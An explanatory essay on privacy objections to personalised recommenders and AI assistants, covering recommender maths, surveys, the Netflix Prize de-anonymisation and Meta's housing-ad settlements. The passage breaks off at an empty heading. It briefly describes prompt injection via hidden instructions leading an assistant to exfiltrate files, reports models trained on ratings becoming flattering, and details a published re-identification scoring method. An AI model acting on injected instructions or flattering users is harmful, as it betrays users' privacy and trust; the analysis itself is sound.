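# How privacy objections to personalised AI recommendation change the products that get built

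## What personalised products know about people, and why privacy advocates object

A recommender is software that chooses and orders items, such as films, posts, goods or advertisements, for a user. Most large recommenders are personalised, meaning that they use data about each user to decide what to show. Netflix does this with films, social media companies with posts, and now the makers of AI assistants with conversation. Privacy groups, regulators and many users have objected since the 2000s. In response, companies have cancelled projects, stopped using facts such as age or sex, added switches that turn personalisation off, asked for consent, delayed assistants and redesigned systems to expose less data. Judging any of these changes requires knowing how the product used the data.

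### How a recommender predicts what someone will like

The textbook method is matrix factorisation. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give the predicted rating of item *i* by user *u* as a sum of four parts:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + q_i^{T} p_u$$

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The user offset *b_u* is how far this user tends to rate above or below that average, and the item offset *b_i* is how far the item's ratings tend to fall above or below it. The last part multiplies two vectors, or lists of numbers. The vector *p_u* describes the user's tastes, and *q_i* describes the item on the same scales.

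Suppose the average film gets 3.6 stars. Ana tends to rate films 0.2 below average, and this film usually gets 0.4 above average. Ana's vector is (0.8, −0.5) and the film's is (1.0, 0.2), where the first number might run from escapist to serious and the second from mainstream to quirky. Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives a match score of 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.5) × 0.2 = 0.7. Ana's predicted rating is then 3.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 4.5 stars. Ben also tends to rate films 0.2 below average, but his vector is (−0.6, 0.5), so his match score is −0.5 and his predicted rating is 3.3 stars.

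Only the match term can make Ana's list differ from Ben's. The average and Ana's offset are the same for every film, so they don't affect the order of her list. Each film's offset does affect the order, but it is the same for every viewer, so without the match term everyone would get the same list, ordered by general approval.

The software finds these numbers by adjusting them until its predictions come close to the ratings it already has. It penalises large values so that a handful of ratings cannot produce an extreme profile. Real systems use perhaps 20 to 100 scales, and nobody chooses what they mean. When Koren and colleagues plotted the strongest scale in Netflix's data, one end held lowbrow comedies and horror aimed at a male or adolescent audience, and the other held serious films with strong female leads. The software had used only ratings, yet a user's place on that scale is a proxy,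 or indirect hint, for their sex and age. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) still fits the same average and offsets to a large public set of film ratings before it models anyone's taste.

### Where personal data enters, and the trouble with newcomers

Behavioural data records what a person did, and ratings are the form of it that people hand over knowingly. Koren and colleagues point out that a company can also learn from purchases, browsing, searches and even mouse movements "regardless of the user's willingness to provide explicit ratings". Demographic data consists of facts about the group a person belongs to, such as age, sex or place of residence, and contextual data describes the present moment. Netflix lists behavioural data among its inputs, including viewing history and how long a member watched a title, along with the time of day, the member's preferred languages and the device.

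Behavioural and demographic data both enter the formula by extending the user's vector:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + q_i^{T}\Big[\,p_u + |N(u)|^{-1/2}\sum_{j \in N(u)} x_j + \sum_{a \in A(u)} y_a\Big]$$

*N(u)* is the set of items the user has watched or bought, and *A(u)* is the set of the user's known attributes, such as an age band or a postcode. Each item contributes a vector *x*, and each attribute contributes a vector *y*. The terms can also vary with context. Koren and colleagues vary them with time, so that the offsets and the user's tastes change from month to month.

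The extension matters most for new users. Cleo has just signed up. With no ratings to fit, the penalty on large values keeps her offset and taste vector at zero, so the prediction for Ana's film is 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0, the same as for any other new user. Engineers call this the cold start problem. When Cleo enters her age and postcode, the vectors for those two attributes add up to (0.15, −0.05), which makes the match 0.14 and the prediction 4.14. She then watches four films without rating any. Their vectors add up to (1.2, −0.4), which the formula divides by the square root of four to give (0.6, −0.2). This adds 0.56, bringing the prediction to 4.70. These numbers are invented, but they show why demographic data is most tempting at the start, when the system has no other information about Cleo because she hasn't watched anything.

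Companies have other ways to make up for missing information about new users. In *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2025) review 220 papers and group the methods by where the extra information comes from: descriptions of users and items, networks of relations such as friendships, the person's record on another service, and a language model's general knowledge. Using friendships or records from other services means finding out about people who have told the company almost nothing. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because new users who see irrelevant suggestions may leave.

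### What a personal assistant adds

A personal assistant is an AI system that answers or acts for one user. It usually personalises more literally than a film recommender does. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that products on the market typically insert information about the user, such as a stored memory from past conversations, into the instructions the model receives. A stranger who obtained Ana's data could read her assistant's notes but would struggle to make sense of her taste vector.

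Personalised assistants also need access to people's apps and data. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* gives the example of asking an assistant to book a table at a good tapas restaurant and invite the book club. The assistant needs access to contacts, calendar, messages and location, and permission to send messages and make bookings. Earlier voice assistants played a song or read out the weather, within fairly tight limits. Newer ones are useful roughly in proportion to how many apps and files they can reach. Some designs also read the screen, such as the prototype described in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), which builds a picture of a person from what they do on their computer.

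### The objections

The organisations that press these objections use different methods. Privacy International, a London charity, campaigns and investigates companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) do similar work in the United States, often through courts and agencies. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of groups that lobbies in Brussels. noyb, which the lawyer Max Schrems founded in Vienna, brings complaints under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Data protection regulators can order changes themselves.

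The oldest complaint is that companies collect too much data. European law requires a company to collect no more personal data than its purpose needs. That works tolerably for a film service, whose purpose is fixed. An assistant's purpose is whatever the user asks next, so almost any data might turn out to be necessary. Privacy International expects developers to seek broad, standing permission because each request for consent adds friction. It wants assistants to get only brief access for one task, with a log the user can check. A user's privacy settings also cannot provide consent for other people. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* points out that a phone holds other people's messages and addresses, and those people never agreed to the assistant's access.

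Personalised products can also infer things that a person has never disclosed. Privacy International gives the example of a playlist called "depressing songs". On its own it reveals little, but combined with recent text messages and the names of their senders, it could suggest how someone feels and why. The group leaves open whether such guesses would be accurate. The objection largely holds either way, because a wrong guess about someone's health can also do harm. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) describes a study of a tool that lets people examine the targeting behind their recommendations. Many participants liked the relevance of the recommendations but disliked the guessing. One had looked at luxury cruises "just for fun" and then saw them everywhere.

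Reusing personal data for advertising has drawn the most organised opposition. EFF and EDRi have campaigned against advertising that relies on tracking, and noyb has brought complaints about it since 2018. They object that people give data for one purpose and the company earns money from it through another. Privacy International worries about assistants partly because the firms best able to build them are also the most used to reusing personal data. Google and Meta depend on advertising revenue, and Amazon sells placement in its shop. The same objection applies to training new models on user data and letting staff review recordings.

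Personal data could also be used to manipulate people. Privacy International imagines a user who joins a boxing class and gets suggestions for gloves from her assistant. She cannot tell whether these are the best gloves or the ones whose maker paid. The same knowledge of her budget, deadline and mood that makes a suggestion helpful would also make a dishonest one effective. Kirk and colleagues found some experimental evidence of a related problem. Training models on people's ratings made them more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and people rewarded this in the short term. But it happened with the model trained on everyone's pooled ratings as well as the one adapted to each person, so the cause seems to be training for approval rather than the use of personal data.

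Discrimination worries civil rights groups as much as privacy groups. A system that predicts what people will buy can also predict what they will tolerate, and a company may use such predictions to charge a higher price or to decide who sees an advertisement for a job or a flat. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) notes that people also fear such indirect harms, including price discrimination, and often worry more about how a company will use their data than about whether it will share it.

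The last objection is that other people can steal or demand whatever data a company stores. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a guest article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a study of 300 AI tools in which more than 4% of prompts and 20% of uploaded files contained confidential information. Courts may order companies to hand over conversations, as they already do with e-mail. An assistant that can act increases the risk, because an attacker doesn't need to break into the database. Instructions hidden in an image, or in the name of a shared playlist, might make the assistant send out private files or attempt a purchase. This is probably the hardest objection for a company to answer with a promise, because it applies even if the company behaves perfectly.

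### The case for personalisation

The formula provides the best argument against doing without the data. Without the match term, every user gets the ranking that suits the average rater. Users with mainstream taste hardly notice, but someone who likes Hungarian documentaries has to search for them, and the people who make them lose an audience. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point, arguing that good recommendations for new users, and of new items, are a matter of fairness as well as profit.

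People also use what these systems offer. Netflix has said, according to Quartz, that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing, though the figure doesn't measure what members would have watched otherwise. Assistants can help with things that matter more than films, such as health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. It found that 34% use chatbots for health, of whom 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful. Among all adults, 22% said they turn to chatbots because they cost little or nothing. Chatbots may be the more private option for the 18% of adults who said they use them for health information they are uncomfortable talking about.

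Another argument appeals to liberty. If an adult would rather have a useful assistant than keep their calendar private, it is not obvious why anyone should overrule them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1980 that, under normal competition, voluntary exchange will produce the efficient amount of disclosure, and neither side needs outside protection.

The benefit of using an individual's own data is less certain than the companies' enthusiasm suggests. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the two models trained on human ratings to a generic one, but the model adapted to each person did only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's ratings together. A model given a description of the user in its prompt did worse than both. However, the sessions lasted under an hour on average and tested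 conversation, so they could not show the value of an assistant with access to information such as its user's flight times.

### What people tell pollsters

Stigler's argument holds only if people know what they are trading and are content with the terms. Surveys give little sign of either. In a 2023 Pew survey of more than 5,000 US adults, 81% were concerned about how companies use their data and 67% understood little or nothing of what companies do with it (reported in 9to5Mac, 2023). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 71% said the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure and 3% said more secure. In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 54% of people who never use chatbots called concern about "how my personal information will be used" a major reason, second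 only to lack of interest at 60%.

In the same survey, 49% of adults said they use chatbots and 71% expected AI to make their information less secure, so at least a fifth must do both. Some people who use chatbots for health have similar reservations. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% of these users were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable. The public as a whole is probably warier, since these people already use the tools.

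People's willingness to use AI varies with the task. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a US survey of 1,082 people in April, 33% would not consider using AI for product recommendations, 42% would not for health advice and 50% would not for advice on a personal matter. Some of this reluctance must come from distaste for the technology rather than the intimacy of the task, since 52% also would not have AI write an e-mail.

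Survey wording matters a lot, and interested parties write some of the questions. People v. Big Tech, a network of campaign groups, commissioned a YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland in spring 2024. It found 61% in favour of ending behavioural profiling by default on social media and 9% against. The campaign's definition told respondents that platforms use their data "to keep you longer on the platform", which gives a bad motive and mentions no benefit. Given the wide margin, a neutral question might well have found a majority too, but 61% is probably on the high side. EMARKETER's *Personalized AI hits a ceiling as users resist tracking* reports that 59% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI using their e-mails to personalise advertisements, and that 31% had given an AI platform a false name or birthday. These figures call for similar caution because they come from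 Cloaked, a seller of privacy tools.

Kirk and colleagues asked which kinds of personalisation people mind. Their participants preferred systems that ask users for their preferences to systems that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

### The privacy paradox

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the "privacy paradox". Cofone collects the standard evidence. In one experiment, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. In another, shoppers chose the cheaper of two shops even though it asked for more sensitive data, and showed no preference when the prices were equal.

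When researchers asked people how much money they would accept to let their information become public, the average was 5.47 times what people would pay to keep it private. For other goods, the ratio is typically 2.92. There may be no single price that shows how much someone values privacy, because the answer depends heavily on whether they start out having it. This matters for product design because few users will pay to stop data collection that is on by default, even though few may be willing to sell their data when asked to opt in.

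The legal scholar Daniel Solove denies that there is a privacy paradox. He argues that a general attitude is different from a particular choice, so a person who cares about privacy can sensibly give one shop an address. Others accept that there is a gap between people's attitudes and their choices, and blame present bias. The service is available now and the harm is distant and vague, so people give in to temptation.

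Cofone's own explanation is uncertainty, and it rests on an argument about delayed payments. Offered $100 now or $150 in a year, many people take the $100, but if both payments are pushed back by three months, they switch to the $150. Uncertainty about being paid can explain this switch without any weakness of will. Suppose the firm promising the money is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have only a 20% chance of surviving each year, and nobody can tell which. The chance of payment in a year is then 60%, which makes the $150 worth $90, less than $100 in hand. With the delay, the $100 is worth about $83 and the $150 about $85, because a firm that survives the first three months is more likely to be the safe kind. If everyone knew the risk to be a steady 40% a year, the $100 would be worth more in both cases. Someone deciding whether to spend ten minutes on privacy settings is similarly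 uncertain, because they can't estimate how likely they are to be harmed.

The two accounts predict different behaviour, so Cofone can test them against each other. People who know they are prone to temptation should want to bind themselves in advance, while people who face an unknown risk should want to keep the freedom to change their minds. Participants in his online experiment favoured flexibility over commitment, and he concludes that uncertainty causes most of the apparent inconsistency. However, people who do not foresee their own temptation have no reason to want commitment either, so the result is stronger evidence against self-aware temptation than against temptation in general.

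Other explanations focus on the product. Some scholars blame manipulative design and unequal power, and *Disclose with Care* (2026) mentions default settings, trust in the recipient and a feeling of invulnerability. One new reason people disclose information to AI may be that no human is listening. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) found the odds of disclosure about eleven times higher where people perceived both "structural similarity" and "non-humanity" in the system. People are probably also more willing to share data when they can see a benefit. Despite their early worries, two of the five people who tried the prototype in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* wanted to keep using it and thought of ways to give it more data, though a sample of five is very weak evidence.

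The remedy depends on the explanation. Protective defaults should help if temptation is to blame, but if the problem is uncertainty, Cofone argues, people need clearer information and a right to have data deleted once they learn what can be done with it. Some participants in *Why am I seeing this* instead expressed what researchers call privacy resignation, meaning they knew what was happening but felt unable to change it. Because such people may leave a privacy switch untouched however much they care, low use of the switch is poor evidence of consent.

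## How a privacy complaint stopped the second Netflix Prize

In March 2010 Netflix cancelled a $1 million contest because of pressure from two computer scientists, a law professor, the staff of a regulator and four subscribers who sued. Such pressure is unusual, since most people who dislike how a company uses their data do nothing the company would notice. The researchers' paper, the regulator's closing letter and the company's statements are all public, so readers can see which pressures came just before the decision and which had already failed.

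### The first contest

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict subscribers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had made between December 1999 and December 2005. Contestants could use these to train their software, and Netflix held back other ratings to score the entries. Each published rating consisted of a film title, one to five stars, a date and a number in place of the subscriber's name.

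Netflix said that more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries took part. In September 2009 it awarded the prize to a team of seven that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky, whose account of matrix factorisation appeared the same year. The rules required the winners to publish their methods, so other companies and universities benefited too.

Netflix assured contestants that the data contained nothing private. It had removed names and addresses, released less than a tenth of its records and altered some of the ratings. The company suggested that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify themselves in the data.

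### Finding one person among 480,189

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas, posted a draft paper two weeks later showing that this was wrong. The published version, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008), starts from the fact that each person has rated only a tiny fraction of all films, so two people's lists rarely overlap much. To compare two records, the researchers divided the number of matching entries by the number of films that either person had rated. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record scored above 0.5, even when the researchers compared only the lists of films, without stars or dates.

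The attacker begins with a few facts about one person: some films they rated, roughly how many stars they gave and roughly when. A chat at work might supply these, or a blog, or reviews on a public website. Some of the facts can be wrong. The attacker then gives every record in the data a score:

$$\text{Score}(r') = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\log n_i}\left(e^{-|\rho_i-\rho'_i|/1.5} + e^{-|d_i-d'_i|/30}\right)$$

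The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. For each film *i*, *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it, *ρ* is the star rating the attacker believes the person gave, and *d* is the date in days. The same letters with a dash are the rating and date in the candidate record *r′*. (The paper prints the exponents without the minus signs and absolute values, but the method needs them, since a closer match has to score higher.)

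Suppose Ana tells a colleague about two films, a blockbuster that 100,000 subscribers rated and a documentary that 100 rated. A record that matches the blockbuster exactly, in both stars and date, scores 2 ÷ ln(100,000) = 0.17 on that film. A record that is off by one star and 15 days on the documentary scores 1.12 ÷ ln(100) = 0.24, so an approximate match on the rare film counts for more than an exact match on the popular one.

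The weighting makes sense because rare films rule out more people. Picking one record out of 480,189 takes about 19 yes-or-no questions, if each halves the number of candidates. Learning that Ana rated the blockbuster leaves 100,000 candidates, which is equivalent to about two questions, while learning that she rated the documentary leaves 100, equivalent to about twelve.

The highest-scoring record may belong to a stranger, because Ana may not be in the published sample. So the attacker subtracts the second-highest score from the highest, divides by the standard deviation of all the scores, and accepts the match only if the result exceeds 1.5. With a top score of 1.9, a runner-up at 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the result is 3.5 and the attacker accepts the match. If the runner-up had scored 1.7, the result would be 1.0 and the attacker would reject the match. Narayanan and Shmatikov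 tested this rule by deleting the target's record and running the search again. With enough starting information, the search usually returned no match.

They report these rates for attackers who know the exact star ratings:

| What the attacker knows | Records identified |
|---|---|
| 8 films, of which 2 may be wrong, and dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 films, and dates to within 3 days | 68% |
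| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, of which 2 may be wrong, and no dates | 84% |

Other accounts give different numbers. EPIC's *Netflix Cancels Contest over Privacy Concerns*, for example, reports that six films identify 99% of people, which leaves out the two wrong ones. The case in the last row of the table is more common than it sounds, since 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the top 500.

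These rates all come from simulated attacks, in which the researchers took the attacker's knowledge from the dataset itself and made it less precise. They show how many people an attacker could find after learning a few of the films they had rated. There is little evidence on how many Netflix members a stranger could identify in practice. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried about 50 users of IMDb, a public film site whose terms restricted how much data they could collect, and matched two. The best-matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best, so coincidence is very unlikely, although nobody confirmed the matches. One of the two users had privately rated films about politics and religion, and films with gay themes, and these ratings revealed more than the user's public reviews did. The researchers called this a proof of concept and declined to estimate what share of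 IMDb users they could find.

Netflix's alterations to the data did little to hinder the attack. The researchers found two people they knew in the data and compared the published ratings with the originals. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one person and 5 of 229 for the other. The researchers suspected that adding enough noise to defeat the attack would also ruin the data for the contest. This seems right, because a recommender and an attacker both rely on the details that distinguish one person's taste from another's.

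### The sequel and the warning

Netflix called the researchers' claims "absolutely without merit", by their account, and the contest ran for almost three more years. In August 2009 the company announced a second contest. The first had dealt with members who had rated 50 or more films on average, while the second was about people who rated rarely or never, which is known as the cold start problem. Netflix promised contestants the data that helps most with this problem, in a set of more than 100 million data points that included members' ages, sexes, ZIP codes (US postcodes), genre ratings and previously chosen films. It set no accuracy target, because neither the company nor the judges knew how much contestants could predict from such data. Instead, $500,000 would go to the leading team after six months and another $500,000 to the leader after 18.

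Paul Ohm, a University of Colorado law professor who had just written a long article on re-identification, told Netflix to cancel the second contest. His post, *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*, appeared on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Earlier research had found that sex, ZIP code and full date of birth together single out 87% of Americans. Netflix planned to release age instead of date of birth, but Ohm calculated that for many people this would still narrow the possible matches to a few hundred at most.

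If anything, his estimate understated the risk to Netflix's customers. If a ZIP code's 10,000 residents are spread evenly over two sexes and 80 years of age, about 60 people share each combination. Netflix had 10.6 million members, or about one American in thirty, so about two of those 60 would be members. A customer who complained posted what he said was the company's reply, which mentioned "broad age ranges" and altered data. Ten-year ranges would raise the number of members to about twenty, and one unusual film could then be enough to identify the target.

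Ohm did not blame Netflix for the first release, because it had consulted computer scientists and other experts were surprised by how easily the attack worked. But he argued that, legally, the company could no longer claim to be surprised. Its privacy policy allowed it to disclose ratings "on an anonymous basis", and that defence was much weaker after a published paper showed the records were not anonymous. The Christian Science Monitor's *Could a new Netflix contest put private customer data at risk?* was among the press reports that covered his warning.

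The attention to age and ZIP codes was slightly misleading. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back at the earlier paper, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) say that paper's main lesson was that attackers no longer need demographic data. Blurring a few demographic details does little to protect privacy when each record also contains hundreds of films. Even if Netflix had dropped all the new fields, subscribers could still have been identified from their film ratings, as they could in the 2006 data.

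### The regulator and the lawsuit

Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, contacted Netflix on 13 October 2009 and set out their concerns in a letter on 3 November. Mithal (2010), an official in the agency's privacy division, described those concerns when she closed the inquiry. Staff were concerned that outsiders might re-identify customers and that, given what Netflix had previously told customers about disclosure, the release might breach section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices.

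The lawsuit followed on 17 December. Its four named plaintiffs included a lesbian mother from Ohio who sued as Jane Doe because she did not want her interest in gay and lesbian films "broadcast to the world". According to Courthouse News Service's *Class Accuses Netflix of Willful Data Breach*, the plaintiffs wanted an order stopping the second contest and at least $2,500 for each affected subscriber.

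The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which Congress passed after the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, were made public. As Proskauer's *Netflix sued for largest voluntary privacy breach to date* (2009) explains, the act forbids a video company to knowingly disclose information that identifies a person as having requested particular films. It also requires companies to destroy such information within a year of no longer needing it.

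The plaintiffs might not have won. Netflix had published no names, so a court would have had to decide whether records "identify" a person if a skilled outsider could link them to that person, and whether Netflix disclosed them knowingly in 2006, before anyone had demonstrated the attack. But the potential damages made going to court a bad risk for Netflix. At the minimum of $2,500 for each of 480,189 subscribers, they would have come to $1.2 billion, about 1,200 times the prize.

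Netflix settled the suit and cancelled the sequel on 12 March 2010, the day the FTC closed its inquiry. Netflix promised the agency that it would release any future dataset only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use, add safeguards against re-identification, and talk to FTC staff first. Mithal noted that closing the inquiry did not mean Netflix had or had not broken the law. No court ruled on the matter either.

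The lawsuit probably played a smaller part in the cancellation than Associated Press' *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010) suggested when it reported that the suit triggered the retreat. The FTC had been asking questions for two months before the plaintiffs filed, and the statement by Neil Hunt, Netflix's chief product officer, reproduced in KDnuggets' *Next Neflix Prize cancelled due to privacy concerns* (2010), names both the FTC and the lawsuit. The suit made going ahead more expensive, but Netflix would still have had to deal with the FTC if it had settled with the plaintiffs.

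### Whether science lost

Many people in the field were unhappy with the outcome. The editor of KDnuggets, a data mining newsletter, called the cancellation "a big loss for research" and said that he and most subscribers would gladly volunteer their records. He also pointed out that the researchers had shown only that some people were identifiable. A commenter on Ohm's follow-up post, Princeton CITP's *Netflix Cancels the Netflix Prize 2*, guessed that the first contest had sped up data mining research by five to ten years, and knew of no case of anyone being harmed.

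The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that releasing the data was harmless. An employer who looked up a job applicant's films would have no reason to announce it, and harm could still occur later because nobody can take back a dataset once thousands of people have copies. Readers of the New York Times report *Netflix Cancels Contest Plans and Settles Suit* (Lohr, 2010) disagreed about how much a film list matters. One thought the potential harm was minimal because Netflix carried no pornography. Another replied that his choices were nobody's business, whether or not he had anything to hide. A third asked what might happen to someone in China whose list included films about the Dalai Lama.

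In an open letter to Netflix three days after the cancellation, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2010) called it a sad day. They had assumed that any second release would either include only customers who had opted in or use a system that protected privacy. They offered to help build such a system, in which contestants would analyse the data through an online service without receiving a copy. It might use differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person.

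The security researcher Dan Kaminsky argued in the comments that the researchers had proved no company could safely publish such data, so companies would stop, and Netflix had no reason to fund a research programme for the people who had embarrassed it. He expected outsiders to extract the records even if Netflix kept them behind an online service. He thought Netflix could have spent the same $1 million by hiring ten vetted teams for $50,000 each and paying the best team a further $500,000. He guessed that this would have produced an improvement of 5% to 8% without the bad press.

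Narayanan replied that differential privacy avoids the need to anonymise records, because it limits what the answers to queries reveal. In principle, that meets the objection about extraction. But in 2008 he and Shmatikov had written that such tools could handle only limited kinds of computation, while the contest's leading entry then combined 107 techniques. Kaminsky was probably right about the incentives and too pessimistic about the technology. He also expected the vetted teams in his alternative to work in secret and publish nothing, which would have given up most of what science gained from the first contest.

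Other organisations continued to run prediction contests using anonymised personal data. Lohr (2011) reported that the retailer Overstock was offering $1 million for better product recommendations and that the Heritage Provider Network, a Californian medical group, was offering $3 million for predicting hospital admissions. But in 2010 researchers lost one unusually rich dataset for studying how much age, sex and place of residence improve recommendations for new users, a question that hardly anyone outside large companies could study.

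### Publishing data and using it in-house

The case is strong evidence that removing names does not make published records of individual behaviour reliably anonymous when those records are detailed. It is also hard to anonymise them by adding noise without spoiling the data. In their 2019 paper, Narayanan and Shmatikov list later attacks of the same kind on location data, credit card records and browsing histories. They want companies to have to prove that nobody can link a dataset to individuals, instead of leaving critics to prove that somebody can.

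The attack is much weaker evidence about what Netflix did on its own computers. It requires a copy of the records, and a member who sees only a list of suggested films doesn't have one. Netflix's promises to the FTC concerned future releases, so the company could still analyse viewing histories or test demographic data itself. The two researchers accept that removing names still has some use inside a company, because staff are then less tempted to look up people they know.

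Objections to a company's internal use of data need grounds other than its exposure to outsiders. In March 2011 a Virginian named Peter Comstock sued Netflix for keeping customers' rental histories long after they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Hunton's *Netflix sued for allegedly violating movie renters privacy*. His complaint would have applied even if no outsider had ever seen the data. Worries about manipulation don't depend on exposure either, and Narayanan and Shmatikov note that they can arise in advertising even when nobody links the data to a real name.

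### From complaint to decision

The pressure on Netflix built up in stages that recur in other privacy disputes. Someone exposes a problem, publicity spreads it, a law or regulator gives critics leverage, and the company then has to choose a response. The timing suggests that this leverage mattered most. The exposure came in October 2006 and the study had reached the press by late 2007, but Netflix still announced a second contest using more personal data. Netflix dropped the plan five months after the FTC contacted the company.

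A company in this position has about seven options, and most of them were open to Netflix:

| Response | What it meant, or would have meant, for the second contest | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Netflix's final choice | Outside researchers never got the data |
| Delay | Netflix told the FTC it would suspend its plans | Buys time but leaves the data as identifiable as before |
| Ask consent | Release only the records of members who opt in | Volunteers may have unusual tastes, and outsiders could still identify them |
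| Remove data | Leave out age, sex and ZIP code | Film histories still identify people, and the contest was about members with little else on record |
| Make a regional version | Follow stricter rules only where the law demands them | Little use here, since the regulator and the statute covered Netflix's home market |
| Redesign | Run contestants' programs on Netflix's computers, or give vetted teams access under contract | Fewer people can explore the data |
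| Carry on | Netflix's response from 2006 to 2009 | Possible damages of $2,500 or more per person |

Netflix also lost little by cancelling. The contest was a research project beside the main product, and no member lost a feature when it ended. Better predictions may also have been losing some of their value to Netflix. A comment under the research blog post *Netflix Challenge 2 Canceled* summarises a later article on why the company never put the winning entry into service. When films came by post, a customer who chose badly had to wait days for another, whereas someone streaming could switch films immediately. Netflix was already promoting streaming when it announced the sequel. A company whose critics object to the recommender itself would lose far more by cancelling it, and is more likely to choose a response further down the table.

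## Pressure to stop targeting people by age, sex, race or belief

Advertising pays for Facebook's whole service, so the company could not abandon targeting. When civil rights groups and then the US government objected to how it chose audiences for housing advertisements, it took age, sex and ZIP code off the menus that advertisers use, and later gave up a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's customers. Black and white users could still see very different advertisements, so in 2023 the company, by then called Meta, began estimating users' race to reduce the difference. European law has restricted the use of different personal data, on grounds closer to privacy.

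### How an advertisement finds its audience

The advertiser first chooses who can see an ad. Advertising Law Updates' *Meta Reaches Settlement Regarding Housing Ads* describes Meta's old menus, which let advertisers select people by race, gender, religion, age or marital status. Advertisers could also draw a red line around an area on a map to exclude everyone who lived there.

An advertiser that is unsure whom to target can ask a platform for a lookalike audience. The advertiser supplies a group, such as its current customers, and the platform looks for other users who resemble them. If a letting agency's customers are mostly white, the lookalikes probably will be too, even if the agency never mentions race.

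The platform makes the final choice. The advertiser's selection only settles who is eligible, and most budgets cover a fraction of those people. Each time an eligible user opens the app, the platform holds an auction among the advertisements competing for the space. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula for the winner:

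$$\text{Total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose an agent bids $2 to advertise a flat, and the advertisement has a quality score of 0.01. The platform predicts a 3% chance that Ben will click and a 1% chance that Ana will, so the advertisement is worth 0.07 for Ben and 0.03 for Ana. If a shoe advertisement is worth 0.05 for both of them, Ben sees the flat and Ana sees the shoes.

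If the predictions differ in the same way for many other men and women, mostly men will see the advertisement for the flat, even though the agent asked for it to be shown to everyone. This can happen even if the platform doesn't know anyone's sex. Pershan and McCrosky (2023) imagine a platform that has data only on hair length and learns that short-haired people click more (*No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act*). Meta accepts that people's interests and activity could affect how advertisements reach different groups even without demographic targeting.

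### The American settlements

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. The Fair Housing Act forbids housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin, and in 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook. They settled in March 2019. According to Search Engine Journal, advertisers offering housing, jobs or credit could no longer target by age, gender, ZIP code or "multicultural affinity", or use any detailed targeting option that appeared to relate to a protected trait.

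Meta later extended the limits to Canada in 2020 and to Europe in 2021, according to its *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026. In January 2025 it widened the US credit category to all financial products and services. Advertisers in these categories must generally include all adult age groups and all genders. In the US and Canada they must also include everyone within at least 15 miles of any place they select, so a landlord advertising one flat must target an area of about 700 square miles.

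The 2019 settlement dealt mainly with what advertisers could select, and the auction still favoured the people who seemed most likely to click. In these categories, Facebook replaced lookalike audiences with a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, but a later audit, which Imana and colleagues cite, found persistent demographic bias in both tools.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had filed its own complaint in August 2018, covering ad delivery as well as targeting. That dispute ended in June 2022, when the Justice Department sued Meta and settled the same day. It was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum penalty available.

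That sum was trivial for Meta, but the other terms went further than those of 2019. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to give the government 30 days to object to any new targeting option for housing advertisers. Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System so that the audience that saw a housing advertisement more closely matched the audience eligible to see it.

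### How the Variance Reduction System works

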